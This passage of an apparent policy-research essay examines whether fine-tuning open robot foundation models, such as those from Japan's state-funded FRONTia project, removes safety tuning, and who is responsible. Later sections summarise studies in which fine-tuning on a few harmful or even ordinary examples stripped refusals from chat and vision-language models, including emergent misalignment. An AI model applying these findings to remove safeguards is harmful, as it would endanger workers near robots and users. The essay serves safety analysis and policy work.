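# Responsibility for safety tuning when states release open robot foundation models

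## What is released, and who changes it before it moves a machine?

A robot foundation model is a large neural network trained on broad data that engineers can adapt to many robots and tasks. Industrial robots have traditionally followed programs that specialists write for one product and rewrite when the product changes. With a foundation model, a factory instead starts from a system that already links pictures, words and movements, and trains it further on examples of the new job. Governments, including Japan's through its FRONTia project, have begun to fund these models and open them to industry.

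Developers can also train a model to refuse dangerous instructions, detect hazards or keep its movements within limits, which is called safety tuning. When a factory adapts the model to its own machines, it changes the same numbers in the model that safety tuning adjusted, so it can unintentionally weaken the tuning. Several organisations may have handled the model by then, and no single rule determines which of them must test for the damage or repair it.

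### From camera image to movement

Many robot foundation models are vision-language-action models, or VLAs, which take camera images and an instruction and output robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, writes such a model as a probability distribution, π(A | I, ℓ, q). I is the current images from one or more cameras, ℓ is the instruction in words, and q is the robot's own readings, such as its joint angles. A is a "chunk", a list of the next movements, 16 in some models and 40 in others.

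Inside the model, a visual encoder converts each image into numbers that describe it patch by patch. A language model combines these numbers with the instruction. An action decoder then produces the movements. In many recent models, the decoder starts with random noise and refines it into a smooth path in a few steps. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, find this three-part design throughout the field.

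The model runs far more slowly than the motors it steers. OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, produces about six outputs a second on a high-end consumer graphics card, according to Kadam and Parsa. A common industrial servo loop, which corrects the motors, runs about 1,000 times a second, as the robotics engineer Deepak Jayaraj notes in *Robotics will not have a clean Llama moment* (2026). The model therefore supplies a chunk of movements at a time, and the robot's controller carries them out. In the simplest arrangement, the robot uses no new image until the chunk ends, an interval that Li and colleagues describe as a visual blind spot. In *On the Efficiency of LoRA Fine-Tuning for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Ferchau, Pommer and Axenie (2026) trained an industrial arm with chunks of 30 movements, or half a second at their recording rate, which is long enough for a hand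 to enter the camera's view. Most VLAs also work only from the present image, so their next calculation doesn't account for a hand that has just passed behind the rim of a bin.

Developers build a VLA in stages. They start with a vision-language model that has learned from internet images and text what a bolt or a stove looks like and what people say about it. They then train it on robot demonstrations, in which a person typically steers a robot by remote control while the system records images and movements. OpenVLA's developers used 970,000 such recordings, and the American company Physical Intelligence used about 10,000 hours of them for its model π0. For GR00T N1.7, a model for humanoid robots, the chipmaker NVIDIA (2026) added more than 20,000 hours of first-person video of people working with their hands. Finally, developers post-train the model on a smaller set of examples from the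 specific robot and task.

The usual method in the robot stages is imitation. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make this quantity as small as possible:

L = −E[ Σₜ log π(aₜ | oₜ, ℓ) ]

Here aₜ is the movement the demonstrator made at time t, oₜ is what the cameras and joint sensors had recorded up to then, and E is the average over all demonstrations. Training makes the model more likely to reproduce the demonstrator's movements. The formula has no term for people, force or speed, but a model can learn to slow down near a hand if the demonstrators did so. Demonstrations in which no hand appears contain nothing that would preserve that behaviour.

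### What open weights allow

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers set during training. GR00T N1.7 has three billion of them. A model has open weights when its developer publishes them so that others can run and change the model. NVIDIA released GR00T N1.7 for commercial use and published the command that starts fine-tuning on a single graphics processor. A firm with the weights can run the model inside its factory without having to send images of the production line outside. It can also train the model further and, where the licence permits, sell the result. The developer cannot see any of this and cannot recall a faulty copy. Google kept more control over its Gemini Robotics model, whose vision-language part runs on cloud servers.

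Fine-tuning, meaning further training on a smaller set of data for a particular robot or task, is nearly always necessary. Ferchau and colleagues tested the untuned π0 on a UR5e, an arm with six joints, in four assembly tasks. One task was to find the right bolt among others on a tray and place it in a bin. The arm completed none of the steps in any task. The researchers then recorded 200 demonstrations per task, about five and a half hours in all, and trained every parameter of the model on them. After this training, the arm completed 76% of the steps, over 20 attempts per task.

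The amount of data a job needs depends heavily on the starting model. In *How Many Demonstrations Does a VLA Need?*, Chand and Villa Floran (2026) fine-tuned six VLAs on simulated tabletop tasks. With 432 demonstrations across ten tasks, five of the six models succeeded in 97 to 99% of attempts. With 50, the same five succeeded in 31 to 94%. On a real humanoid, NVIDIA's *GR00T-N1.7-ApplePnP-V1* (2026) used 402 demonstrations for a single task, picking up an apple and putting it down again. A few hundred demonstrations is typical, and a small team can record that many in days.

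Full fine-tuning changes every parameter. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original numbers alone and trains a small correction beside them. Where a layer of the network multiplies its input x by a table of numbers W₀, LoRA computes

h = W₀x + (α/r)BAx

and training changes only B and A, two narrow tables whose width r, the rank, the engineer chooses (α is a scaling factor). For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, W₀ holds a million numbers; at rank 32, B and A hold 64,000 between them.

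A correction of that size can still change behaviour a great deal. Using LoRA at rank 32, Ferchau and colleagues came within two percentage points of full fine-tuning, a gap too small to distinguish from chance in 80 attempts. But they also retrained the whole visual encoder, which accounted for more than 400 million of the 496 million parameters that changed. The arm's progress fell to 14% when they froze the encoder, and to 15% when they froze the entire vision-language part and trained only the action decoder.

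Chand and Villa Floran found a similar dependence in Physical Intelligence's models. With the vision-language part frozen, success on long tasks fell from 98% to 47% for π0.5, the successor to π0, while three recent GR00T models from NVIDIA lost at most six percentage points. The difference is probably because NVIDIA kept that part largely fixed during its own training, although the two families differ in other ways too. This matters for safety because a model's ability to tell a hand from a metal part lies largely in the vision-language part. The original developer's choices determine whether a factory can leave that part alone or has to retrain it to get useful work out of the arm.

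Hardware is not much of a barrier to fine-tuning. Ferchau and colleagues ran LoRA at rank 32 on a consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory and full fine-tuning on a data-centre card with 80 GB. Memory needs vary with the model and set-up. *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning of π0.5 takes more than 120 GB, and in *Bridging Embodiment Gaps* (2025) even LoRA on OpenVLA took an 80 GB card. A firm without the hardware can rent it if it is willing to send its recordings to a cloud company.

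### The chain from provider to factory

Up to five parties help build and run a robot that uses a publicly released model. A public provider, meaning a state body or an organisation that a state funds for the purpose, develops the base model and publishes its weights. Another company may build a robot model on that base by adding demonstrations and an action decoder. The robot maker supplies the arm and its controller. An integrator combines the robot, tools, software and safeguards into a working installation, and may fine-tune the model in the process. The robot application and its safeguards together form a robot cell. The deployer, a factory or other employer, runs the cell among its workers.

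One firm may fill several of these roles. A large manufacturer can act as its own integrator and tune its own models. In the apple-picking case, NVIDIA built the vision-language model (on an existing architecture, Qwen3-VL), the robot model based on it and the final fine-tuned version. Only the robot came from another company, Unitree. NVIDIA still writes in the model card that anyone who integrates the model must test it further with data from the particular use. Other chains are longer, such as the plan Jayaraj describes to run a model from the start-up Skild AI on the electronics manufacturer Foxconn's assembly lines. Skild also works with the robot makers ABB and Universal Robots. NEDO, the Japanese agency that funds industrial research, has laid out a robotics project in similar layers, from a shared data platform and foundation model to domain-specific models and use in the field.

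The first model in the chain may be unable to control a machine. Noetra, the company that leads model development for FRONTia, is starting with a model for language and reasoning. It plans one that also handles images, video and audio by fiscal 2028 and aims for one for physical environments by fiscal 2030, according to NEC's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* (2026). A robot company that uses an early release has to add the movement controls itself. The provider can train such a base model to refuse a dangerous request in Japanese, but not to slow an arm down, because the model has no output that moves an arm.

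### Three things that go by the name of safety tuning

Refusal training, familiar from chatbots, teaches a model to decline dangerous instructions, such as an order to swing a part at a colleague. It fits VLAs awkwardly because many of them output only movements, so they can refuse only by standing still. In a factory cell, the instruction may also be the same sentence all day, which leaves few dangerous instructions to refuse.

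Training for hazard recognition deals with harmless instructions in dangerous scenes, such as "Pick up the next part" when someone's fingers are in the bin. Ryo Hanai (2026), in *フィジカルAIに関する取組みとVLAの評価*, a talk from Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology on evaluating VLAs, groups the interpretation of instructions and of scenes under "semantic safety". Testers can measure it with pictures and questions, without a robot. One test question is whether it is acceptable to leave a kitchen with the stove still on.

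Movement training is meant to keep force, speed and contact within limits. Tests that use pictures and questions show little about whether it succeeds. Hanai gives the example of carrying a slippery cup without dropping it. One model may manage this and another may not, and for now the only way to find out is to run the robot. Good results on hazard recognition are weak evidence about movement, because a model could correctly label every hand in a set of photographs and still drive the robot's arm past a real hand at full speed.

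A safety function, by contrast, lies outside the model. It is a control function, such as a protective stop, whose failure would raise the risk of injury and which must meet a stated reliability. For example, a laser scanner watches the floor in front of a cell and, through the safety controller, stops the arm when somebody steps in. It does this whatever the model outputs, and fine-tuning does not change it. An ordinary speed setting in the robot's software also limits the arm from outside the model, but it is a safety function only if it meets the required reliability. Hanai calls limits in the lower controller the conventional method and notes that general physical quantities are easy to cap, but that AI becomes involved again when the right limit depends on the task. An arm that may move fast with an empty gripper but must move slowly when it holds a sharp part near a person needs some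 way to tell the two situations apart.

### A bin-picking cell

Suppose a public provider has released a VLA with safety tuning that makes an arm slow down when a hand comes near. An integrator downloads it for a factory that wants an arm to pick metal parts out of a bin and lay them on a conveyor. The integrator's staff record 200 demonstrations, which would take perhaps an hour and a half at the pace of Ferchau and colleagues. They keep bystanders out of the way while they record, and they steer the arm quickly. Then they fine-tune the model on a workstation.

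The tuned arm works faster and drops fewer parts than it did with the released model, but it no longer slows when a hand is near. Nobody decided on this change, and the acceptance test misses it because it counts only parts per hour and drops. The usual research measures would miss it too. Chand and Villa Floran count successful attempts, and Ferchau and colleagues count completed steps, but neither count shows how an arm moves around people.

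Two faults could explain the change. The retrained visual encoder may no longer pick out the hand in the image, or it may still do so but the action decoder, after training on 200 examples of fast movement, no longer links a hand to slower movement. A worker beside the bin could not tell which fault had occurred, and a repair for one might not fix the other.

The cell also has a protective stop, which the fine-tuning did not change. When a worker reaches in to free a jammed part, whether the stop halts the arm in time depends on how the integrator designed it and whether anyone was relying on the model to slow the arm first.

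## Which states release robot models, and what do their terms say about safety?

The public provider in the bin-picking cell is hypothetical. Its nearest real counterpart is FRONTia, a five-year project in which Japan's government is paying for a national foundation model for robots and automated factories. That name appears in press coverage such as Cawley (2026), *Nvidia is building the world's first 'national AI'*. The official title translates roughly as "development of multimodal foundation models with a view to AI robots and physical AI". Multimodal models handle images, video and sound as well as text, and physical AI means AI that controls machines.

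Japanese officials have published the project's basic plan, call for proposals, special contract terms and scheme for judging results. These documents contain conditions about performance, intellectual property, technology leaks and carbon emissions, but none about injuries to people who work near a robot. They also contain no instructions for firms that fine-tune the model.

### Who does what in FRONTia

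The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) gives public money to NEDO, which manages the project and commissions the work. METI also convenes a "governing board", and NEDO sets and revises the project's targets in line with the board's conclusions. Noetra and the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) submitted the winning proposal, according to NEDO's one-page summary, *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業*. Noetra builds the model and supplies it to users, and AIST leads exploratory research with institutions in Japan and abroad.

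There are 13 of these institutions, including Oxford and Cambridge, according to the Taiwanese news report *日本44家巨頭結盟共組「Noetra」，斥資兆圓打造國家級AI平台，確立技術主權！* (台灣產經新聞網, 2026). One of their five research themes is coordination between people and robots. This is the closest the project comes to addressing the safety of the worker beside the bin, although "coordination" could mean working together efficiently as easily as keeping a safe distance.

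Noetra is a private company whose core members are Sony, SoftBank, NEC and Honda. Hironobu Tamba left SoftBank to run it, according to *Noetra's CEO calls his robot AI startup a 'last chance' for Japan* (Stan, 2026). NEC says Noetra has 44 investors in all, led by manufacturers, so some of the companies whose factories will one day deploy the model own part of its developer. That could help reports of failures reach Noetra, though the published terms do not require anyone to send them.

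NEDO commissioned the model rather than subsidising a company's own project. In its basic plan, *「AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」基本計画*, NEDO argues that the initial investment in processors is too large for a private Japanese company alone, and that foreign trade controls could determine whether the market for a general-purpose model succeeds or fails. The choice affects responsibility because a body that commissions work can specify what it wants and take ownership of the result.

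NEDO's call for proposals, *「AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」の公募要領* (2026), capped each proposal at ¥383.4 billion for fiscal 2026. NEDO accepted only proposals that covered the whole project, so the cap was in effect the year's budget. 台灣產經新聞網 puts the project's total at up to ¥1 trillion. CNA's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026) puts the investment at about US$6 billion and reports that the government wants 10 million AI-equipped robots at work in more than a dozen sectors by 2040.

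### When the weights come out, and for whom

METI announced on 30 June 2026 that it had selected Noetra, according to TechNews 科技新報's *打造國產 AI 日本政府將金援軟銀「AI 專案」* (2026), and the company began work in July. NEDO planned to sign a first contract in late August that would run until March 2028. The project ends in March 2031, the last month of Japan's fiscal 2030.

METI wants Noetra to release the trained weights of at least one model in every fiscal year from 2026 to 2030, according to the ministry's evaluation scheme, *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業 効果検証シナリオ（初版）* (2026). The first release is due by the end of March 2027. Noetra does not appear to have released any weights as of early December 2026.

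METI plans to start with a model about as good as the open models Japanese firms already use, so the early models may not interest robot companies much. It then plans to widen the range of data and deepen the reasoning step by step. By March 2029, NEDO also wants a model that can generate artificial training data for other companies' models.

That use differs from a chain in which each firm adapts the weights it receives. Suppose a robot company trains its own model on factory scenes that the national model has generated. The robot contains none of the national model's weights or any safety tuning they held. Only the content of the scenes carries over. If they show arms moving quickly in empty rooms, the robot company's model learns from that, much as the integrator's model did from its 200 demonstrations.

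NEDO says it aims to provide the open weights widely to Japanese companies that develop or use models, and according to the project summary, Noetra will publish them "within Japan" while the project is still running. 台灣產經新聞網 reports that Noetra will open its models to Japanese companies under the revised Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, Japan's export-control law. A public download page would let anyone in the world take a copy, so Noetra will probably have to check who its users are. A register of users would also help with safety because, unlike the provider of an ordinary open release, Noetra would know whom to warn about a fault.

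### NEDO will own what Noetra builds

A Japanese law modelled on the American Bayh–Dole Act normally lets companies keep the intellectual property from research they do for the state. NEDO set that rule aside for Noetra's part of the project because, according to its call, the country will gain most if a wide range of businesses can use the model as social infrastructure, without one company monopolising it. AIST's exploratory research stays under the normal rule, and its separate contract terms, NEDO's *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業に関する特別約款（探求枠用）* (2026), deal mainly with costs and subcontractors.

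Article 4 of NEDO's special contract terms, *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業に関する特別約款（開発枠用）* (2026), requires Noetra to transfer to NEDO, free of charge, its patents and other industrial property from the project. The transfer includes copyright in programs, databases, manuals, specifications and any work that the parties intend to license to others. Under Article 9, Noetra must apply to NEDO for permission to use the transferred property. NEDO grants permission if the planned use serves the national economy and the applicant has the technical and financial capacity to carry it out.

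Article 4 does not mention weights. They could fall under several of its headings, but none fits well. Weights are billions of numbers produced by a training run, so they are not obviously a program that somebody wrote, and it is disputable whether copyright covers them at all. They might instead count as know-how, which passes to NEDO when the agency designates it. But an applicant must keep know-how strictly secret, which makes little sense for weights that Noetra is supposed to publish.

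Article 10 could conflict with the aim of wide use. The organisation that made an invention, or a company it names, can ask NEDO for an exclusive right to exploit it. The right normally lasts up to five years, but NEDO can allow longer if the holder needs the time to recover its investment. During that period, NEDO grants no new licences to anyone else. An exclusive right over published weights would stop a factory from using them, though a right over a training method might not. NEDO presumably doesn't intend to block such use, given what it wrote in the call.

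The articles cover in detail who files patents, pays the fees and responds to infringement. They contain nothing on defects in the model, warnings to users or who repairs a release that turns out to be dangerous. However, Article 14 applies NEDO's standard commissioning terms to anything the special terms leave out, so any general duty of care in those standard terms would still bind Noetra. Whether ownership exposes NEDO to claims from an injured worker is a separate question of state liability.

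### What NEDO and METI measure

NEDO's outside experts judged proposals under seven headings:

1. fit with the project's aims, including respect for others' intellectual property and protection against leaks of technology
2. technical targets, with numbers
3. soundness of the plan
4. track record and team
5. ability to bring in varied and capable developers
6. a route to wide use, in which many companies build specialised models on the base
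7. publication of results, with a clear strategy for what to open and what to protect

Under the third heading, bidders had to identify the main risks and explain how they would respond. The call lists technology, data and computing resources, "etc." as examples. A bidder could have discussed what happens when a factory retrains the model under "etc.", but would have earned no separate marks for it. The Japanese word for safety, *anzen*, also means security, and the call uses it only in passages on national security, export control and secret patents.

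NEDO also used the call to pursue public aims beyond technical matters, but the safety of people near robots was not one of them. Bidders had to show that their work would help cut Japan's carbon emissions, and had to set targets for this. They could earn extra points for official certificates as good employers of women, parents or young people.

The reviews have the same gap. Every year a committee of outside experts evaluates the performance of the models whose weights Noetra is to release, and the result helps decide whether the project continues. METI describes more frequent reviews, with quarterly check-ins and a fuller review about every six months that must approve the next budget request or payment. It plans to publish the results of these reviews, except for confidential material. For now, the expected measures are standard benchmarks of knowledge, logical reasoning and reasoning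 over images and sound. METI also counts energy efficiency as part of performance.

Beyond the benchmarks, METI will count released models, papers at major conferences (30 in fiscal 2026) and private investment. Its main target for 2030 is to have the national model used by at least 80% of the domestic companies that receive a certain amount of state support and are putting physical AI into practice. METI defines "using" as building a specialised model on top of the national model or developing with data that model has generated. The ministry will count this step as success, although safety tuning can be lost in the process, and it has no measure of that loss.

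There are reasonable grounds for this approach. Noetra's first model will not control any machines, so force limits and protective stops would be out of place in its targets. NEDO has also arranged to revise its performance measures every year because methods for testing multimodal models are unsettled. It has allowed for safety in one of the three work packages, which covers evaluation methods for physical AI. It is also hiring outside analysts to follow technical trends, check progress and recommend changes, according to the specification for their contract.

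The defence works for movement but not for hazard recognition, which testers can already measure without a robot. Hanai, who has described such tests, works at AIST, one of five organisations that published a quality-management guideline for multimodal AI, with evaluation protocols, in May 2026. They published it under another NEDO project, according to Washinmura's *Establishment of an AI Safety Foundation to Support Safe Collaboration Between Humans* (2026). The guideline came out two months after the FRONTia call, so NEDO could not have expected bidders to follow it, but NEDO could add it at any yearly review.

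In the Japanese documents, NEDO also says it wants a model that companies can use "with peace of mind" (*anshin shite*) while protecting their factory data. The phrase reflects worries about depending on foreign models and losing industrial secrets, though it can sound like a promise of safety.

### Japan's other robot models

FRONTia is one of several ways Japan funds robot AI. GENIAC, an older state programme for generative AI, helps private developers pay for computing. In May 2026 METI and NEDO briefed applicants to a new branch of GENIAC for robot foundation models. NEDO's slides from that briefing, *公募説明会* (2026), describe the scheme as a subsidy. A subsidised developer ordinarily keeps its model and chooses its own licence, so the state will have less say over the terms of these models than over Noetra's. They could also reach factory floors sooner than Noetra's, since their developers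 are working on robots from the start.

NEDO has commissioned the AI Robot Association (AIRoA) to set up a data platform for robot foundation models, according to Chiang's *Japan's NEDO commissions AIRoA to build data platform for robot foundation models*. The choice of recordings for the platform matters for safety because many companies may train on them. A factory could also add recordings of robots slowing down for people to its own fine-tuning data.

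State and private releases also mix. AIRoA, NEC, SoftBank, Sony and the robot makers Fanuc and Yaskawa intend to join NVIDIA's Cosmos Coalition, which is to build open models for physical AI, according to Evertiq's *Nvidia partners with Japan firms to advance physical AI* (2026). Three of these companies are core members of Noetra. A Japanese integrator may well end up with a model that combines an American base, publicly funded data and a private company's fine-tuning, each under different terms.

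### Releases in China, Bulgaria and Korea

Other governments vary in how directly they are involved in the models they support. China's national science ministry and the city of Beijing helped to set up the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit institute. In 2025 the institute released RoboBrain 2.0, which interprets scenes and plans tasks for robots, under the Apache License 2.0, a standard open-source licence. The main results it reports are scores for spatial reasoning and planning.

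The Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics is a company whose founding shareholders include a state-owned machinery group and private firms such as Xiaomi and UBTech. It has published open models, among them Pelican-VL in 2025. A counterpart in Shanghai, set up jointly by national and local authorities, became known for releasing the open design of a complete humanoid robot. Unlike a ministry, such a company has its own assets, contracts and insurance, and a factory with a complaint can deal with it as with any other supplier, whoever owns the shares.

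INSAIT, a largely state-funded research institute within Sofia University in Bulgaria, released SPEAR-1 in 2025. It is a true VLA, so it is closer to the hypothetical release in the bin-picking cell than anything Noetra plans before 2030. INSAIT built it to perceive depth and distance, and reported that it matched or beat Physical Intelligence's models with about a twentieth of the robot demonstrations. The reported comparison measured task completion, so it doesn't show whether better distance perception helps an arm keep clear of a hand, though it might.

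South Korea is at an earlier stage. Its industry ministry launched the K-Humanoid Alliance of companies and universities in April 2025, with a shared foundation model for robots planned for 2028.

The table compares the releases that have known tests or advice with two from private companies: openpi, through which Physical Intelligence publishes π0 and its successors, and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7.

| Release | State's role | Access | Tests or advice from the developer or funder |
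|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTia models (Japan) | METI funds, NEDO commissions and owns the intellectual property, a private company builds | Weights for developers and users in Japan; licence left open in the project documents | Regular performance reviews; no safety target |
| RoboBrain 2.0 (China) | State-backed non-profit institute | Apache License 2.0 | Scores for spatial reasoning and planning |
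| SPEAR-1 (Bulgaria) | Largely state-funded institute | Open weights | Task success on robot arms |
| openpi (United States) | None | Apache License 2.0 | Warning that the models may not work on other robots |
| GR00T N1.7 (United States) | None | Open weights, commercial use allowed | Integrators must test further with data from their own use |

So far, state-backed models have not come with stricter safety terms than those from private companies. NVIDIA, a private company, gives integrators the clearest instruction in the table.

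### What "as is" shifts

The Apache License shows how open releases usually deal with responsibility. The licensor provides the work "as is", with no promise that it suits any particular purpose. Users must judge whether the work is appropriate for their use and accept the risks of using it. The licensor is not liable for damage unless the law requires it or the licensor has agreed to liability in writing.

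These clauses limit the integrator's claims against the provider. If the integrator in the bin-picking cell finds that the arm no longer slows near a hand, it will have great difficulty arguing that the provider broke a promise, because the provider made none. It also can't demand a repaired version.

The clauses have much less effect on anyone else. The worker at the bin never accepted the licence, so gave up no rights under it. The factory bought a working cell from the integrator, and the integrator's promises in that sale stand regardless of what the provider disclaimed. A private licence also can't remove a regulator's powers. Legislators have made some laws more lenient towards free and open-source software, but a licensor can't create such an exemption by writing "as is".

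The Apache License also requires anyone who passes on modified files to mark them as changed. The factory would already know that the integrator had altered the model, and the marking would not show whether the alteration had affected the model's behaviour near people.

NVIDIA has tried a stronger clause. Under a 2025 version of its Open Model License, users lost their rights if they weakened a safety guardrail in the model without adding a substantially similar one that suited their use. This comes close to a duty to repair, but it is hard to apply to a case like the bin-picking cell. The clause fits a filter or a technical lock better than a learned tendency to slow down, and the integrator didn't know that it had weakened anything. NVIDIA wouldn't know either, and even if it found out, withdrawing the licence would punish the integrator without slowing the arm.

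### What a model card shifts

A model card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its training, tests, limits and intended use. It usually has less legal force than a licence. A statement that a model is for research does not prohibit a factory from using it unless the licence makes research use a condition. Physical Intelligence's notes for openpi are informative rather than binding. The company says it developed π0 for its own robots and does not expect every attempt to adapt it to another robot to succeed. This is a fair warning about performance, but it may not prompt an integrator to consider the risk of injury.

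NVIDIA's instruction to test further is more useful, because an integrator that ignores it will find it hard to argue later that it had no reason to test. A model card that tells integrators to adapt and test the model also shows that the provider expected them to change it, so the provider would struggle to describe fine-tuning as a misuse it could not have foreseen.

The larger weakness of a card is that it describes the model as released. A provider could truthfully report that its arm slowed for a hand in 98 of 100 trials, but once the integrator has fine-tuned the model, that figure describes weights that are no longer in use. A factory manager who reads the card might be more reassured than if there were no card, and would be worse off for it. Checking whether the figure still holds requires repeating the trials on the tuned model, which is possible only if the provider has published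 the test as well as the score.

NEDO has more power over safety terms than most public funders because it will own most of the rights in Noetra's work. Before the first weights are released, it can still write a licence that requires a published safety test, or that requires the test to be repeated after fine-tuning.

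## Does fine-tuning remove safety behaviour?

A licence that makes integrators repeat a safety test is worthwhile only if fine-tuning often weakens safety. It often does in chat models, and researchers have measured the loss many times since 2023, including after training on harmless data. The evidence on robots is thinner. Studies from 2026 show fine-tuned robot models carrying out dangerous tasks almost as readily as safe ones, but those models probably had little safety behaviour to begin with. Nobody appears to have tested whether a robot arm that slows near a hand still does so after its model is fine-tuned for a factory job.

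### Why imitation does not protect caution

Fine-tuning uses the same imitation loss as a robot model's original training. It starts from the released weights, θ, and looks for the change to them, Δθ, that minimises

L(Δθ) = −Σᵢ Σₜ log π(aᵢₜ | oᵢₜ, ℓ; θ + Δθ)

Here i numbers the demonstrations and t the moments within each one. As before, a is the operator's movement, o the sensor readings and ℓ the instruction. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) write the loss for chat models in the same form in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, with the desired answer in place of the movement. Models such as π0, which refine noise into a path, are trained to minimise a squared error instead, but that error is also computed only over the recorded moments.

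In the bin-picking cell, the loss is a sum over 200 demonstrations, none of which shows a hand. A tuned model that still slows for hands could have exactly the same loss as one that doesn't, so nothing in the calculation favours the model that slows.

Indifference alone would leave the old caution where it was. The danger comes from shared weights, because the same numbers produce the arm's movements with and without a hand in view. After one small training step of size η, the probability of some other movement a′ in some other situation o′ changes by roughly

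Δ log π(a′ | o′) ≈ η Σᵢ Σₜ ∇log π(a′ | o′) · ∇log π(aᵢₜ | oᵢₜ)

Each ∇ is a list with one entry per weight, showing how a small change to that weight would change the probability of the movement. The dot multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Let o′ be a picture of the bin with a hand in it and a′ a fast reach. The picture differs from the training pictures in only a few patches, and the operators demonstrated fast reaches, so the two lists will probably have the same sign for many weights. The sum is then positive, and a fast reach towards a hand becomes more likely even though nobody demonstrated one.

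If the released model used largely separate weights for hands, the sum would be close to zero and the caution would survive. Either result is mathematically possible, so someone has to measure which one occurs. For language models, *Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing* (2025) reports that the weight changes that improve a task overlap with those that matter for safety, and gives this as the reason fine-tuning on harmless data can damage safety.

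The way engineers prepare robot data adds to the problem. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that every demonstration in imitation data begins with a task and ends when the robot has completed it, so the model never sees an example of being asked to hold still. Some data pipelines also delete the steps in which the robot doesn't move. If an operator had stopped the arm to avoid hitting a colleague's hand, such a pipeline would have deleted the stop.

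### Chat models lose refusals, even on harmless data

Qi and colleagues tested two chat models that are now well out of date, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions before and after fine-tuning and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples raised its "harmfulness rate", the share of answers with the worst grade, from 1.8% to 88.8%.

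Integrators don't want to remove safety behaviour, so the tests with harmless data matter more here. After one pass through Alpaca, a widely used collection of ordinary instructions and answers, the harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama-2. Dolly, another ordinary collection, did slightly less damage. In tests on Alpaca, higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened safety more, while extra passes through the data did not necessarily weaken it further.

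Qi and colleagues also joined Llama-2 to a visual encoder and trained the pair on conversations about pictures. The harmfulness rate rose from 0% to 18.8%. Developers of robot models take a similar step when they build the underlying vision-language model.

*Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) reports the same pattern in LLaVA, a vision-language model built on the chat model Vicuna. On the dangerous questions in a test called XSTest, the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna gave unsafe answers 9.5% of the time and LLaVA 26.5%. Removing harmful examples from the training data did not prevent this increase. The share of XSTest's harmless but dangerous-sounding questions that the model answered properly also rose, from 74% to about 91%, so training had made the model more likely to answer both kinds of question.

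### Harmful data can spread a long way

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on computer code with security holes, and the models then gave toxic answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where "misalignment" means behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intended. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not occur when the training code was secure, or when the insecure code had a stated educational purpose. Recordings of a robot arm picking parts out of a bin are more like the secure code than the insecure code.

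Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, extended the experiment to Gemma3-4B, a model that takes images and text and answers in text. They collected about 1,800 photographs of faces, each paired with a leading question and a racially stereotyped answer, and fine-tuned the model on 1,500 of them with LoRA, which trains a small correction alongside the original weights. They then asked the model questions on other topics, 250 about everyday photographs and 150 without a picture. A second AI model graded three answers to each question from 0 (no misalignment) to 100, and the researchers kept the worst of the three scores.

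On the everyday photographs, the original model scored 1.37. A correction of rank 8, the smallest tested, raised the score to 39.12, rank 128 raised it to 70.71, and rank 256 to 71.38. Scores also rose with rank in between, including at rank 32, which Ferchau and colleagues used on their industrial arm. A smaller correction therefore does less damage, but it does not guarantee safety.

Text-only questions produced much lower scores, 1.19 at rank 8 and 41.19 at rank 128. Anyone who tested the rank-8 model with text alone would have judged it safe. This may be the study's most useful result for an integrator, since text questions are the easiest test to run.

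Gulati and Raval also diluted the harmful answers with harmless ones. With only 10% harmful data, the score was still 39.12. They report the same score and margin of error for rank 8 with entirely harmful data, so one of the two may be a copying mistake. The grader was also instructed to count a wrong description of the picture as misalignment, and one tuned model that described a skydiving scene that was not in the photograph scored 95. Some of the rise may therefore come from the model becoming worse at recognising images or less coherent.

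The study tested a model that only answered questions, despite the word "agents" in its title. The training data were deliberately harmful, unlike a factory's. The study shows how far damage can spread from a narrow set of pictures, but it provides little evidence of how much damage 200 ordinary demonstrations would do.

Later work gives some reason to expect a smaller effect. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six language models on several harmful datasets, in 12 model-dataset combinations. For each combination, they measured how far 822 test questions were from the training data in the original model's internal representation. The further a question was from the training data, the less harmful the tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. Rewriting the training data from advice into code, or from code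 into advice, while keeping the content the same reduced the effect by 52.5% on average.

Robot recordings are very different from conversations, so a few hundred of them are unlikely to make a model generally hostile. They could still make it less cautious when there is a hand in the bin, because that scene, with the same bin and the same camera, is very close to the training data. It is an open question whether the pattern that Li, Dai and colleagues found in harmful text also holds when harmless robot data makes a model less cautious.

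### From answering to acting

Models that act on a computer fall between chat models and robots, and researchers can count the tasks they complete. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, trained language models on harmless demonstrations of web browsing and programming, much as an integrator trains a robot model on harmless demonstrations of picking. They then gave the models harmful tasks and counted how many each one refused and how many it completed. The table's last column shows the remainder, the tasks a model neither refused nor finished.

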